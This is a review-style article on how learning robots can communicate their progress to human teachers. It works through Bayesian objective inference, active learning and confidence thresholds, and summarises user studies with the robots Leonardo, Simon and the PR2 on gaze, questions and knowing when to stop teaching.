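# How a learning robot can show its human teacher what it has learned, when to stop teaching, and how to test it safely

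## What a teacher can see of a robot's learning

Robot learning from people is a branch of robotics in which a person teaches a robot a task by demonstrating it, correcting the robot or judging its attempts, instead of writing a program. The teacher might be a care worker, a plant grower or someone at home, and usually knows the task well but little about robotics or machine learning. After an hour of teaching, the teacher knows which examples they gave but not what the robot learned from them. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a gap between what the robot has learned and what the human thinks it has learned. In the worst case, according to the review, the teacher cannot predict the robot's behaviour until after extensive testing.

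### Teaching signals and the teaching loop

A robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Its objective is what it is trying to achieve, which engineers write as a reward function, a formula that gives each motion a score. Some learning methods copy the teacher's policy directly. Others use the teacher's input to work out the objective, and the robot then computes motions that score well on it. An objective can apply to situations the teacher never showed, but it can also have errors that appear only when the situation changes.

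*Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, 2025) sorts what teachers do into four main signals. For example, a teacher might be training a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a desk with a laptop on it. The teacher can give a demonstration, for instance by guiding the arm around the laptop by hand. They can give a correction by pushing the arm aside while it moves. Once the robot has finished, they can give an evaluation, such as "good", "bad" or a number. They can also give a ranking, which orders several of the robot's attempts from best to worst.

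Demonstrations are concrete and suit complex tasks, but they cover only the situations the teacher thought to show, and the teacher must be able to perform the task. Corrections take less effort when the robot is nearly right, provided the teacher can spot the error. Evaluations are easy to give but not very specific. A rating of "bad" doesn't show what the robot should have done, and people grade inconsistently. Rankings capture preferences that people would struggle to put a number on, but the best of several attempts may still be poor. Baraka and colleagues give the example of a powered exoskeleton whose wearer can hardly compare two uncomfortable walking gaits.

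*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) presents a method that lets a robot combine all three kinds of teaching. Some of its tests used a simulated teacher that knew the correct reward. This makes learning easier to measure, but those tests don't show how well a human teacher could judge the robot's progress.

Lay people come up with most of these signals on their own. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of training, and asked in an open question how they would help. Their answers included evaluation, correction and demonstration, as well as telling the robot facts, such as where the furniture stood. Sometimes they chose to hold back, either to test whether the robot could manage or because they thought, just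 from watching the videos, that it had already learned the task ("I think the robot has it all").

Baraka and colleagues, 19 researchers writing after three workshops, define the field as a loop in which a robot and a person influence each other as they interact, and the robot gets better at a task as a result. Much other work leaves out the robot's influence on the person, because engineers either collect the demonstrations first and train the robot afterwards or treat the teacher as a fixed and reliable source of answers. Real teachers tire, get frustrated and change their approach. The researchers therefore consider it desirable for the human to understand how the robot learns and why it acts as it does. They also warn that the pursuit of general-purpose robots trained on massive datasets may push interactive teaching aside.

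### How a robot infers an objective

In one example from *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a person pushes away a robot arm that is carrying a cup of coffee over their laptop. After four corrections, the arm avoids the laptop without help.

The arithmetic behind this kind of learning is short. The robot describes each path by a few features, such as its length and how far it runs above the laptop. The reward of a path ξ is a weighted sum of those features:

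R(ξ; θ) = θ · Φ(ξ)

Here Φ(ξ) lists the features of the path ξ, and θ lists their weights, or how much each feature matters. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) uses this form, with θ* for the teacher's true weights. The robot starts with different weights and has to move them towards θ*.

Suppose the direct path is 1.0 metre long, with 0.3 metres of it above the laptop, and a detour that avoids the laptop is 1.7 metres long. If the teacher cares only about length, at −1 per metre, the direct path is better because it scores −1.0 and the detour scores −1.7. If the teacher also minds coffee passing above the laptop, at a further −6 for each metre above it, the direct path's score falls to −2.8 and the detour becomes the better choice.

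People are not perfectly consistent, so the robot treats the better path as more likely but not certain. A common rule makes the probability of a path proportional to exp(βR), where a higher β means the robot expects the teacher to follow the objective more closely. With β = 2 and only these two paths to choose from, the probability of taking the detour is 0.2 for a teacher who wants the shortest path and 0.9 for one who wants to protect the laptop.

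The robot's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the objectives its teacher might have. Let it begin at 50% for each, and let the teacher lead the arm on a detour. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of what the teacher did, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(keep away | detour) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

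One detour around the laptop raises the robot's confidence in "keep away from the laptop" from 50% to about 82%, and a second would raise it to about 95%. A direct path across the laptop would instead have lowered it from 50% to about 11%.

With no laptop on the desk, both objectives predict the same path with the same probability, so a demonstration leaves the belief at 50%. The teacher could give twenty flawless demonstrations there without teaching the robot anything about laptops. The robot would also perform perfectly on that desk under either objective, so the teacher could not tell which one it was following by watching it there.

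Regret is the standard measure of the damage. It is how much worse the robot's policy does than the best policy under the teacher's true objective, θ*. If the teacher wants to protect the laptop and the robot has learned to take the shortest path, regret is zero on the empty desk and 1.1 with the laptop in place (−1.7 minus −2.8). The robot cannot calculate regret directly because it does not know θ*, but in some settings it can compute an upper bound.

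With Bayes' rule, a robot can choose only among the objectives it can represent. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), people push a robot arm to keep a cup upright, a goal that the robot's features explain poorly. With a fixed β, the robot treats the pushes as information about the cup's distance from the table and learns the wrong objective. The remedy is to estimate β from the correction itself. When no available objective explains a push well, the estimate is low and the robot changes its belief little or not at all. However, a robot that has set a correction aside may look to the teacher much like one that needs a few more.

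### What the robot can show, and how

A robot might show its teacher its current objective, for example that it now puts 82% on keeping away from the laptop. It might show its training progress, which is how much of the task it has learned over many attempts, such as handling 14 of 20 desk layouts. Or it might show its learning pace, which is how much it improves per demonstration, answer or hour of teaching. For example, the latest three demonstrations might have added one layout to those it can handle.

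These pieces of information do not replace one another. A robot can report high training progress even when it measures that progress against the wrong objective. A slow pace may mean that the robot has almost finished learning or that the teacher keeps repeating the same example. Task progress is the share of a single delivery that the arm has completed, and it does not show what the robot has learned.

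The teacher needs this information mainly to decide when to stop teaching. If they stop too early, there will be situations the robot cannot handle, and they may discover these when the robot is in use or in a risky trial, for example when it spills coffee on a keyboard. Teaching for too long wastes their time and patience on examples that add nothing.

Habibian and colleagues distinguish implicit from explicit communication. In implicit communication, the teacher infers from the robot's behavior what it has learned. If the robot offers a choice between two paths that end in different places, the teacher may infer that it is unsure where to go. If the arm resists a push, the teacher may feel that the robot has not understood. In explicit communication, the robot extracts a signal from what it has learned and presents it to the teacher. It can mark the places it has learned to reach on a screen,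 explain a decision in a sentence, or make a wristband vibrate when it is uncertain.

Implicit communication needs no extra equipment, but people easily miss it. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) compares a new method for choosing where a robot should request demonstrations with an older one called EARLY. Only 7.7% of the participants guided by EARLY realised that the robot was requesting demonstrations where it lacked confidence. Afterwards 38.5% said they had adapted their teaching, often without understanding why the robot needed help there. Participants found the new method, which moved from easy requests to hard ones, more intuitive.

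In *What you need to know about a learning robot*, Beierling, Richter and colleagues (2023) propose that explicit communication should explain only what the teacher has misunderstood or is missing. A full account of the algorithm serves lay users poorly. The researchers asked more than 60 experts to explain one learning algorithm to lay users. Nine gave usable answers, and nearly all of these contained concepts that lay users did not understand. The researchers also cite two misunderstandings from earlier studies. Some teachers use rewards to encourage the robot, which then gives too much weight to whatever it was doing at the time. Others add extra movements to a demonstration so that the robot can follow better, and the robot may learn those movements as part of the task.

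### How teachers fare without help

In *Issues in Human/Robot Task Structuring and Teaching*, Saunders, Otero and Nehaniv (2007) describe a task they expected to cause no difficulty. At the University of Hertfordshire, four people taught a miniature robot, five centimetres across, to lower its gripper arm when a light shone on it and otherwise keep the arm up. They moved the arm through a computer interface while the robot recorded each situation and the matching action. When running on its own, the robot would find the recorded situation closest to the present one and repeat the action recorded with it. The task had four situations, but all four teachers covered only the same two.

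| Arm | Light | Correct action | Did the teachers show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Off | Keep arm up | No |
| Up | On | Lower arm | Yes |
| Down | Off | Raise arm | Yes |
| Down | On | Keep arm down | No |

When the teachers tested the robot, the arm kept going down and immediately coming up again for as long as the light stayed on, which surprised all of them. A person who hears "lower your arm when the light is on" understands that the arm should stay down. The robot had no record for an arm already down in the light, so it used the closest match, in which the action was to raise the arm.

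In a companion study, 12 people showed a robot how to lay a table, and Saunders and colleagues examined four of the demonstrations closely. Participants were told to show each object first and then where it belongs. One person did this clearly and gave each item's position relative to the others. Another said "Put the plate here" and then little more than the names of the remaining objects. The robot was not learning. A hidden operator made it say things like "I understand" each time an object reached the table, which gave the vaguer teachers no reason to be more precise. Because each result is based on only four teachers, the two studies show that people leave things out, but not how often.

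Sena and Howard (2019) define two measures of teaching in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*. Teaching efficacy is the share of task situations that the robot can handle after teaching, ε = |R ∩ B| / |B|, where B is the set of situations it should handle and R is the set it can handle. Teaching efficiency is efficacy divided by the number of demonstrations. If a robot can handle 80 out of 100 situations after five demonstrations, efficacy is 0.8 and efficiency is 0.16. A teacher who overestimates what the robot has learned stops while some situations are still uncovered, which Sena and Howard call undemonstrated states. A teacher who underestimates it gives examples so similar to earlier ones that they add little or nothing, which they call ambiguous demonstrations.

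In their first experiment, 30 novices guided a small arm through a flat maze. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting zone, which the researchers divided into 140 test points. Each person taught under three conditions: without feedback, with a picture of the robot's predicted path from each point (green for success, red for failure), and with the picture plus a set of rules. Median efficiency was 7.6% without feedback and 13.4% with the picture, about 1.8 times as high. Adding the rules made no significant difference (14%). Without feedback, people tended to give too few demonstrations and only seven of the 30 achieved reasonably good results, whereas everyone came close to full coverage with the picture.

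Few real tasks can be shown in one picture, so the second experiment made teachers rely on watching the robot work. Thirty-six staff at a plant nursery taught a robot arm to pick plants from a tray of 100 and drop them in a bin, in three sessions of up to 15 minutes. They were split into four groups of nine. The first group saw nothing until the end of a session, the second saw the robot repeat each demonstration, and the third chose which plants the robot should try. For the fourth, the robot attempted the same five plants after every demonstration, one at each corner of the tray and one in the centre.

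| What the teacher saw | Mean efficiency | Ambiguous demonstrations | Undemonstrated states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing during teaching | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| A repeat of the last demonstration | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| Trials the teacher chose | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |
| Five fixed trials across the tray | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |

The five fixed trials made teaching about 1.7 times as efficient as the average of the other conditions. Teachers who picked their own trials did little better than those who saw none, so choosing the trials is of limited use to someone who does not know what to test. The group with the highest efficiency also left the most of the tray uncovered, as the last column shows. Efficiency is measured per demonstration, so it can be high when a teacher gives a few well-chosen examples and stops too early. Sena and Howard suggest that these teachers either thought they had finished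 or ran out of time. Time must have mattered, because five trials of about 25 seconds each took about two minutes after every demonstration.

Even when demonstrations cover the right situations, they can be hard for a robot to learn from, and a teacher cannot see this by checking that each one works. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) first ran a simulation in which every scripted demonstration succeeded. Robots that learned grasping from consistent demonstrations succeeded in 87.5% of attempts. When the demonstrations varied in path, grip angle or timing, success fell to 10% or less.

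They then studied 20 novices. Half practised with augmented-reality guides to path, grip and speed, and the other half did the same number of demonstrations without them. Afterwards everyone taught without guides. The guided group's robots succeeded in 75% of attempts with a prism and 91% with a cube, compared with 15% and 25% for the unguided group, whose 90 practice demonstrations had brought practically no improvement. A separate group of ten received live warnings about viewpoint, speed, collisions and the arm's reach while they taught, and their robots succeeded in only 20% and 27% of attempts. Two months later, the guided group still had an advantage with new objects. But experts had to work out in advance what that particular learning system needed, and someone teaching a robot a new chore at home has no such expert.

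## Gaze and questions as signs of learning: the robots Leonardo and Simon

Teachers without an expert to advise them can judge what a robot has learned only from the robot itself. Between 2006 and 2010, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Georgia Institute of Technology tried two ways for a robot to show what it had not yet learned. It could look at the objects it was considering before it acted, or ask the teacher a question.

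### A glance before acting

Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, describes Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game for studying how people train a learning machine. Thomaz developed it under the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal. The player trains an animated character, Sophie, to bake a cake from flour and eggs with a bowl, a spoon and a tray. Players cannot give instructions. They send rewards between −1 and 1 with the mouse, and Sophie learns from these by Q-learning, a standard form of trial-and-error learning. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow if Sophie takes action a in situation s, and updates it after each action:

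Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new situation and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action available there. The learning rate α was 0.3, and γ, which sets how much later rewards count, was 0.75. If all estimates start at zero and the player gives a reward of 1 for picking up the bowl, the estimate for that action rises to 0.3. Sophie chooses at random but favours actions with high estimates. A hint from the player could help most when several actions have nearly the same estimate, because Sophie then has no basis for choosing between them.

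In the first experiment, 15 of the 18 players rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. Sophie had not used it yet, so Thomaz concluded that they meant the reward as a hint about what to pick up next, but the program treated it as feedback on the previous action. Players gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training. Many said afterwards that they gave more once they noticed that their feedback was helping.

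Thomaz then added a separate way to give hints. If the player right-clicked on an object, Sophie's next action would involve that object. In one version of the game, Sophie also looked around before acting. The program found all the actions whose estimates were close to the highest, and Sophie looked at the object of each for one second. The player could tell from the number of glances whether one action was clearly ahead or Sophie was undecided.

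More than 75 people played online. Thomaz compared players who could give hints but saw no glances with players who had both.

| When players gave their hints | Without gaze | With gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Sophie had three or fewer equally good options | 85% | 79% |
| Sophie had three or more equally good options | 36% | 48% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because moments with exactly three options count in both rows. Players who saw the glances gave a larger share of their hints when Sophie was undecided, and both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.015 and p = 0.027 in one-tailed tests). However, each glance took a second, so these players had more time to give hints when there were more options, whereas the wait in the other version was always the same length. Part of the effect may come from the longer wait rather than from where Sophie looked.

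The gaze experiment measured when players gave hints, not how fast Sophie learned. In a separate comparison, Thomaz found that hints reduced the number of attempts and failures before Sophie could bake the cake. Better-timed hints might reduce them further.

### Leonardo and the three buttons

Leonardo was a physical robot with an expressive face and 65 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). Thomaz asked 21 people to teach it the names of a red, a green and a blue button by pointing and speaking. They then had to check that it knew the names and get it to switch on all three buttons. In one group, Leonardo's eyes followed the person's pointing hand and face, and it shrugged when it had not understood. In the other group, it looked straight ahead unless it was about to press or point to a button, and it revealed what it knew only when asked. Thomaz discarded three recordings, which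 left nine people in each group.

| | With cues | Without cues |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, all sessions | 105 s | 176 s |
| Average time, no more than one error | 90 s | 82 s |
| Average time, two or more errors | 112 s | 293 s |
| Requests to point to a button | 1.4 | 6.9 |

The overall difference in time was not quite significant (p = 0.082), but the difference in sessions with two or more errors was (p = 0.008). Most errors arose because Leonardo missed a gesture or misheard a phrase. With the cues, someone who wanted to name the blue button might see Leonardo looking at the red one and quickly name that one instead. Without the cues, people noticed the mistake only when Leonardo pressed the wrong button, and by then it was hard to trace. They also had to keep asking Leonardo to point to a button to find out what it knew.

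When there were few errors, the cues saved no time. People who could see where Leonardo was looking tended to hold their gesture until its eyes reached the button, while the others pointed and spoke at normal human speed. Splitting the participants by number of errors also leaves very few people in each group, but the mechanism is plausible and Thomaz could see it on the recordings. Teachers could use Leonardo's gaze to check whether a single lesson had reached the robot, but not to follow its training progress, such as how many of the names it already knew.

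### How Simon chose its questions

A question can reveal more than a glance, because the robot can ask about something that is not in front of it. At Georgia Tech, Thomaz worked with Maya Cakmak and Crystal Chao on Simon, a humanoid upper body with coloured lights in its ears. Simon learned to recognise pairs of paper shapes, one above the other. There were 24 shapes, in four colours, three outlines and two sizes, giving 24 × 23 = 552 possible pairs. A "house", for instance, was a pink triangle of either size above a square of any colour and either size. The teacher laid out a pair and either told Simon whether it was a house or tested Simon by asking.

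Simon used active learning, in which the learner chooses some of the examples that the teacher labels. It kept a list of every rule that fitted the examples so far. A pair has six features (the colour, shape and size of each piece), and each may or may not matter, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the first house. If the next house the teacher shows shares only three features with the first (pink above, triangle above, square below), only those can still matter, which leaves 2³ = 8 rules.

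To choose a question, Simon let the remaining rules vote on each possible pair, with +1 for "house" and −1 for "not a house". The pair whose average was closest to zero was the one Simon was least sure of. This method is called query by committee.

| Change to the last house | Votes for "house" | Votes against | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper piece changes size | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Upper piece changes colour and outline | 2 | 6 | −0.5 |
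| Upper piece changes colour | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Simon can learn nothing from changing the size, because all eight rules give the same answer. Changing only the colour splits the rules evenly, so either answer from the teacher eliminates four. Two more questions of this kind, about the triangle and the square, leave only the correct rule.

A teacher who hears Simon ask for a yellow triangle in place of the pink one can infer that it does not yet know whether the colour matters. The researchers therefore expected active learning to make the robot transparent as well as fast. But some questions were uninformative. To keep its requests simple, Simon could ask the teacher to swap only one piece at a time. If both pieces had to change, it asked for two swaps in turn, and the first might produce a pair it could already classify.

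The teacher also has to recognise the question. *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, by Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, describes a pilot study with nine people in which Simon could not speak. Instead, it pointed at the piece to replace, looked towards a group of shapes and lit its ears in the colour it wanted. Seven people saw these gestures, and five of the seven misread them. One misreading was that red ears meant Simon was angry.

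Those five took an average of 31.9 minutes to teach four concepts, compared with 22.4 minutes for the other four people, two of whom saw no such gestures. Almost 30% of the five's examples taught Simon nothing new, compared with about 16% for the two who saw no such gestures. Chao and colleagues suspect that the five relied on Simon to keep track of what it had seen, while the two without gestures worked through the shapes systematically. The groups are too small for firm conclusions, but the results suggest that a signal people misread can be worse than no signal. Teachers guided by EARLY had a similar difficulty in 2025.

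### Who leads the lesson

For the main study in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) gave Simon a voice, so it could now ask, "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?" Twenty-four people each taught Simon four concepts, with different rules for its questions each time.

| Arrangement | When Simon asked | What some teachers disliked |
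|---|---|---|
| No questions | Never | Dull |
| Constant questions | After every example the teacher labelled | Too many questions, too small a role |
| Occasional questions | After an example that taught it nothing, or once over 80% of pairs could teach it nothing | Questions seemed random |
| Questions on request | When the teacher asked if it had any | Slower, and easy to forget |

The researchers measured accuracy with the F-score, F = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the pairs Simon accepts that belong to the concept, and R is the share of the concept's pairs that Simon accepts. Simon scored higher with questions than without them and needed fewer labelled examples to reach the correct rule. Without questions, only six of the 24 teachers narrowed the possible rules down to the correct one. The three arrangements with questions did not differ significantly in any of these results.

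People did feel differently about the arrangements. Participants rated who had been in control, from 1 (the teacher) to 7 (Simon). Constant questions scored 4.46, close to an even balance, and participants felt significantly more in control under every other arrangement. Some liked constant questions because they no longer had to think, while others felt peripheral. When participants had to choose between occasional questions and questions on request, two thirds chose questions on request. In the pilot, one man felt an urge to "disobey" Simon but sometimes gave in out of "pity". The two people whose robot never asked anything wished that it would, or that they could ask it what it did not understand.

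Cakmak (2012), in *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots*, later called this the balance-of-control problem. It matters for transparency because a teacher who only answers questions may stop keeping track of what the robot knows. One pilot participant said he no longer bothered to think about what Simon might get wrong.

People answered a smaller share of Simon's questions when it asked fewer of them, the opposite of what the researchers expected. One likely reason is that questions asked late in a session were more often uninformative, and teachers tended to notice and ignore these. Another is that people who had led the lesson from the start were reluctant to give up control. If teachers often ignore questions, they also miss what they could have learned about the robot from them.

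### Could teachers tell when Simon had finished?

After each session, Cakmak and colleagues asked the teachers what percentage of future objects Simon would identify correctly, and compared the answers with its true accuracy. Teachers overestimated what Simon had learned when it asked no questions, and underestimated it by a smaller margin when it did. When Simon asked questions, many teachers continued after it had learned the concept, so these sessions were not significantly shorter than those without questions and included about as many uninformative examples.

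The design makes it hard to say how much of this was due to the questions. Everyone taught without questions first, so they had more practice by the time Simon began asking. Each arrangement was also tied to one concept, and participants found some concepts harder than others.

Cakmak and Thomaz explain the overestimates in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, in which 24 people taught Simon what a house is without the robot asking any questions. Most stopped before Simon had narrowed its list to one rule, and some stopped while it still misclassified certain pairs. By that stage the remaining rules disagree about very few pairs, so the teacher's tests seldom expose a problem.

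For example, Simon might be undecided between "a pink triangle above any square" and "a pink triangle above a large square". These rules disagree only about pink triangles above small squares. Two pink triangles and four small squares make eight such pairs out of 552, so a test pair picked at random would distinguish the rules about 1.4% of the time. An active learner would choose one of those eight pairs.

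Questions therefore help most with the last gaps, which teachers are least likely to find themselves, but they do not make it obvious that no gaps remain. In the pilot, one person answered every question Simon asked and taught all four concepts perfectly, but he became "skeptical" when the questions stopped. Simon never announced that it had finished, so he had to guess what its silence meant. He ran many tests and added examples of his own just in case, and about 12% of his examples taught Simon nothing. Cakmak and colleagues left the design of a signal that learning is complete to future work. Later researchers have designed questions to show teachers which preferences a robot has learned, or displayed the robot's uncertainty as a bar on a screen.

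### When the questions stop too early

His doubts were unfounded in this case, but only because the task was so simple. Simon's set of possible rules always included the correct one, so as long as the teacher labelled the pairs correctly, eliminating the others had to leave that one. Most robots generalise from a limited number of examples without such a guarantee, and can assign high confidence to a wrong action.

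Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, show how this happens. Under their method, the robot's policy proposes an action in each situation, together with a measure of confidence. The robot acts on its own only if the situation passes two checks:

- The situation must be similar enough to one the teacher has already demonstrated. In their experiments, the distance to the nearest demonstration had to be less than three times the average distance between neighbouring demonstrations.
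- Confidence must exceed a threshold. To set it, the robot tests its policy on demonstrations held back from training and takes the average confidence of the answers it got wrong.

If either check fails, the robot pauses and asks the teacher what to do. It adds the answer to its data and updates its policy. As more situations become familiar, it asks less often. The teacher can also correct the robot after a mistake, and the robot then records what it should have done in the situation that led to it.

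The thresholds reduce confident errors but cannot rule them out. If the robot's wrong answers had confidences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the threshold would be their average, 0.6, and a mistake made with a confidence of 0.7 would still pass it. Chernova and Veloso chose the average so that a few noisy examples would not make the robot too cautious, and they note that a stricter value is possible.

They tested the method on a simulated motorway. The learner's car drove at a fixed 60 miles per hour through slower traffic and could only stay in its lane or move one lane to the left or right. All versions began with the same 300 demonstrations. The last column gives the share of time the trained car spent in contact with another vehicle on a test stretch. A car that always drove in the middle lane would be in contact 30% of the time.

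| Who chose the demonstrations | Total demonstrations | Time in collision |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher, in advance | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| The robot, with one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| The robot, with several adjustable thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| The teacher, as corrections after mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| The robot's requests plus the teacher's corrections | 703 | 0% |

With adjustable thresholds, the robot learned from fewer than half as many demonstrations as when the teacher chose them in advance, and it had fewer collisions. Its requests worked well for picking examples but were a misleading sign of progress, because in both versions without corrections the robot stopped asking while it was still hitting other cars. Typically it pulled in too close to another vehicle and touched its bumper, and it never asked about this manoeuvre because it was confident in it. A teacher who ended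 training when the questions stopped would have left those errors in place.

The combined method shows the same pattern over time. The robot's requests produced 83% of all demonstrations, most of them in the first few minutes, but 73% of the last 100 demonstrations were corrections by the teacher. Towards the end, the robot did not ask about most of what it still had to learn.

A robot can also go on asking when it no longer needs to. The combined method took about 150 more demonstrations than corrections alone, and Chernova and Veloso attribute the extra ones to requests in situations where the robot would have acted correctly anyway. An inconsistent teacher can cause the same problem. When an obstacle can be passed equally well on either side, people sometimes go left and sometimes right, so the robot's confidence there stays low and it keeps asking. The number of questions therefore depends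 on the threshold and the teacher's habits as well as on the robot's competence.

The extra requests reduced collisions during training, because the car often paused to ask before a doubtful manoeuvre. It was in 188 collisions with the combined method, compared with 278 when the teacher only corrected mistakes. This is a strong argument for letting robots ask questions, even if a lack of questions is weak evidence that they have learned.

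Chernova and Veloso count training as complete only when the robot neither asks for help nor needs correcting. The teacher must therefore keep watching after the questions stop, and be able to recognise a mistake and the decision that led to it. In their experiment, the only teacher was one of the two researchers. In the version that used only corrections, they slowed the simulation from five frames per second to two so that she could correct the car accurately.

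## Signals given while the teacher is demonstrating

When a robot acts on its own, the teacher can watch for mistakes, but during a demonstration the teacher does the task and the robot gives no sign of what it would have done. The teacher could pause to let the robot try, which takes time, or let it ask questions, which gives the robot some control over the lesson. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang et al., 2019), the robot instead predicts the teacher's next action and shows its prediction while the lesson continues.

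### A prediction before each example

The task was to sort objects into bins. The teacher picked up an object, the robot turned its head towards the bin where it expected the object to go, and the teacher then put the object in the correct bin. Because the robot made its prediction before seeing the answer, every demonstration also tested what it had learned.

The robot keeps a belief b(θ) about the teacher's objective and updates it by Bayes' rule, as in the coffee example. To predict the teacher's action a in situation s, it averages over all the objectives it considers possible:

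P(a | s) = Σ p(a | s, θ) b(θ)

The robot shows the action with the highest probability. It moves at a speed proportional to that probability, so a slow turn of the head means that the robot is unsure.

Suppose the robot puts 70% on "objects go in the nearest bin" and 30% on "objects go in the bin of the same shape". It expects the teacher to follow the rule 90% of the time and to choose each of the other two bins 5% of the time. The teacher picks up an object that is nearest to bin 1 but has the shape of bin 3:

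P(bin 1) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645

P(bin 3) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305

The robot looks at bin 1, at about 65% of full speed. When the teacher puts the object in bin 3, the robot's belief in the shape rule rises from 30% to about 89%. For the next object of this kind, it looks at the bin with the right shape, at about 80% of full speed. If the nearest bin also has the right shape, both rules predict that bin, so the teacher cannot tell from the robot's gaze which rule it has learned.

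### When predictions lead to better examples

A teacher who knew exactly what the robot believed and how it learned could work out every prediction in advance and would gain nothing from seeing it. Huang and colleagues therefore simulated teachers who were wrong about the robot in one of three ways:

- The robot started with a strong bias towards the wrong objective.
- It ignored one of the three features that described each object and bin.
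- It learned separate weights for each bin, so it could not represent a match between an object and a bin.

The simulated teachers always chose the example they expected to improve the robot's accuracy most. One type kept a single estimate of what the robot had learned and revised it when the robot's prediction contradicted it. A more sophisticated type considered several possible robots, such as one for each feature that might be missing, and used the predictions to work out which one it was teaching.

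Teachers who saw the predictions gave better examples only when the robot was biased. In the other two cases the robot could not learn the task from any examples, but the predictions still helped most teachers judge its ability accurately. Without the predictions, the simulated teachers greatly overestimated the robot's ability. The sophisticated teacher could even identify the missing feature, but only because its list of possible robots always included the real one, whereas human teachers may never think of the right explanation.

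### Teaching a virtual learner

Huang and colleagues then recruited 87 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. On the screen, two rings of objects surrounded three bins. Objects in the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in the outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Participants had to teach both rules with as few examples as possible.

Each participant taught once without feedback and then once with it. With feedback, an animated learner moved towards its best guess, announced it, and said afterwards whether the guess was wrong. Some participants taught a learner with no initial bias, while others taught one that either strongly favoured the nearest bin or could not take shape into account. After each session, participants rated how well the learner understood each rule, and the researchers compared these ratings with its true accuracy.

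| Learner | Teachers' estimates with feedback | Teachers' examples with feedback | Final accuracy with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No initial bias | Better for both rules | No shift reported | No significant change |
| Biased towards the nearest bin | No significant change | More from the outer ring | Higher |
| Could not use shape | Better for the outer ring | More in total, and more from the outer ring | Lower |

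The results largely match the simulation. Teachers of the biased learner could see it going to the nearest bin every time, so they gave it more examples in which the nearest bin was wrong. Teachers of the learner that could not use shape also saw the problem and kept giving it outer-ring examples until they realised it would never learn the rule. These extra examples may have interfered with what it had learned about the inner ring, which would explain the lower accuracy.

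With all three learners, participants found it much easier to tell what the learner did not know when it gave feedback. However, feedback had no significant effect on how easy they found it to know when to stop. The session with feedback always came second, so practice may explain some of the improvement, although everyone had completed a practice task and a quiz beforehand.

Another group saw a learner that always moved at the same speed. Their choice of examples and their learner's accuracy did not differ significantly from those of people who saw varying speeds. They found it easier to know when to stop, but tended to overestimate how well the learner knew the outer-ring rule. Huang and colleagues suggest that this group interpreted the constant speed as constant confidence.

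### When a look resembles a nod

In the last experiment, 17 students taught the same task to a PR2, a research robot with a movable head. The robot started with the bias towards the nearest bin and could signal only with its gaze. Each student again taught first without feedback and then with it.

Nine participants realised that the robot was looking where it thought the object should go. The others thought it was looking at where the object had come from, or acknowledging the lesson. The confusion arose partly because the robot lowered its head to look at the bin directly in front of it, and this movement resembles a nod. Almost nobody noticed that the speed of the head varied.

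| With gaze, compared with no feedback | The nine who understood it | The eight who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outer-ring examples | Higher | No significant change |
| Robot's accuracy | Higher | No significant change |
| Teacher's estimate of the inner-ring rule | More accurate | No significant change |
| "It was easy to know when to stop" | Agreed more | Agreed more |
| "It was easy to tell what the robot knows" | Agreed more | Agreed more |
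| Number of examples given | No significant change | No significant change |

The last three rows show that a robot's signals can mislead its teacher. People who misread the gaze felt better informed, although their estimates had not improved and their robot had learned no more than before. A teacher who mistakes a wrong prediction for a nod may even think the robot agrees with the correct answer.

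Huang and colleagues did not explain the gaze because they wanted to know whether people would understand it unaided. The experiment therefore compares people who understood the gaze with people who did not, and cannot show what effect an explanation would have had. The nine who understood it may simply have been more attentive teachers. The researchers leave explaining the gaze to future work and advise treating the results as trends, because the sample was small and drawn from one university.

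A robot's gaze can also make it seem to be learning when it isn't. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of them, the robot's gaze and scripted responses gave the impression that it was learning, although its policy never changed. Teachers exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing for a robot that could not benefit. The PR2's gaze did depend on what it had learned, and Leonardo's shrugs depended on what it had understood, but people cannot tell by watching a robot whether its signals are connected to its learning or understanding.

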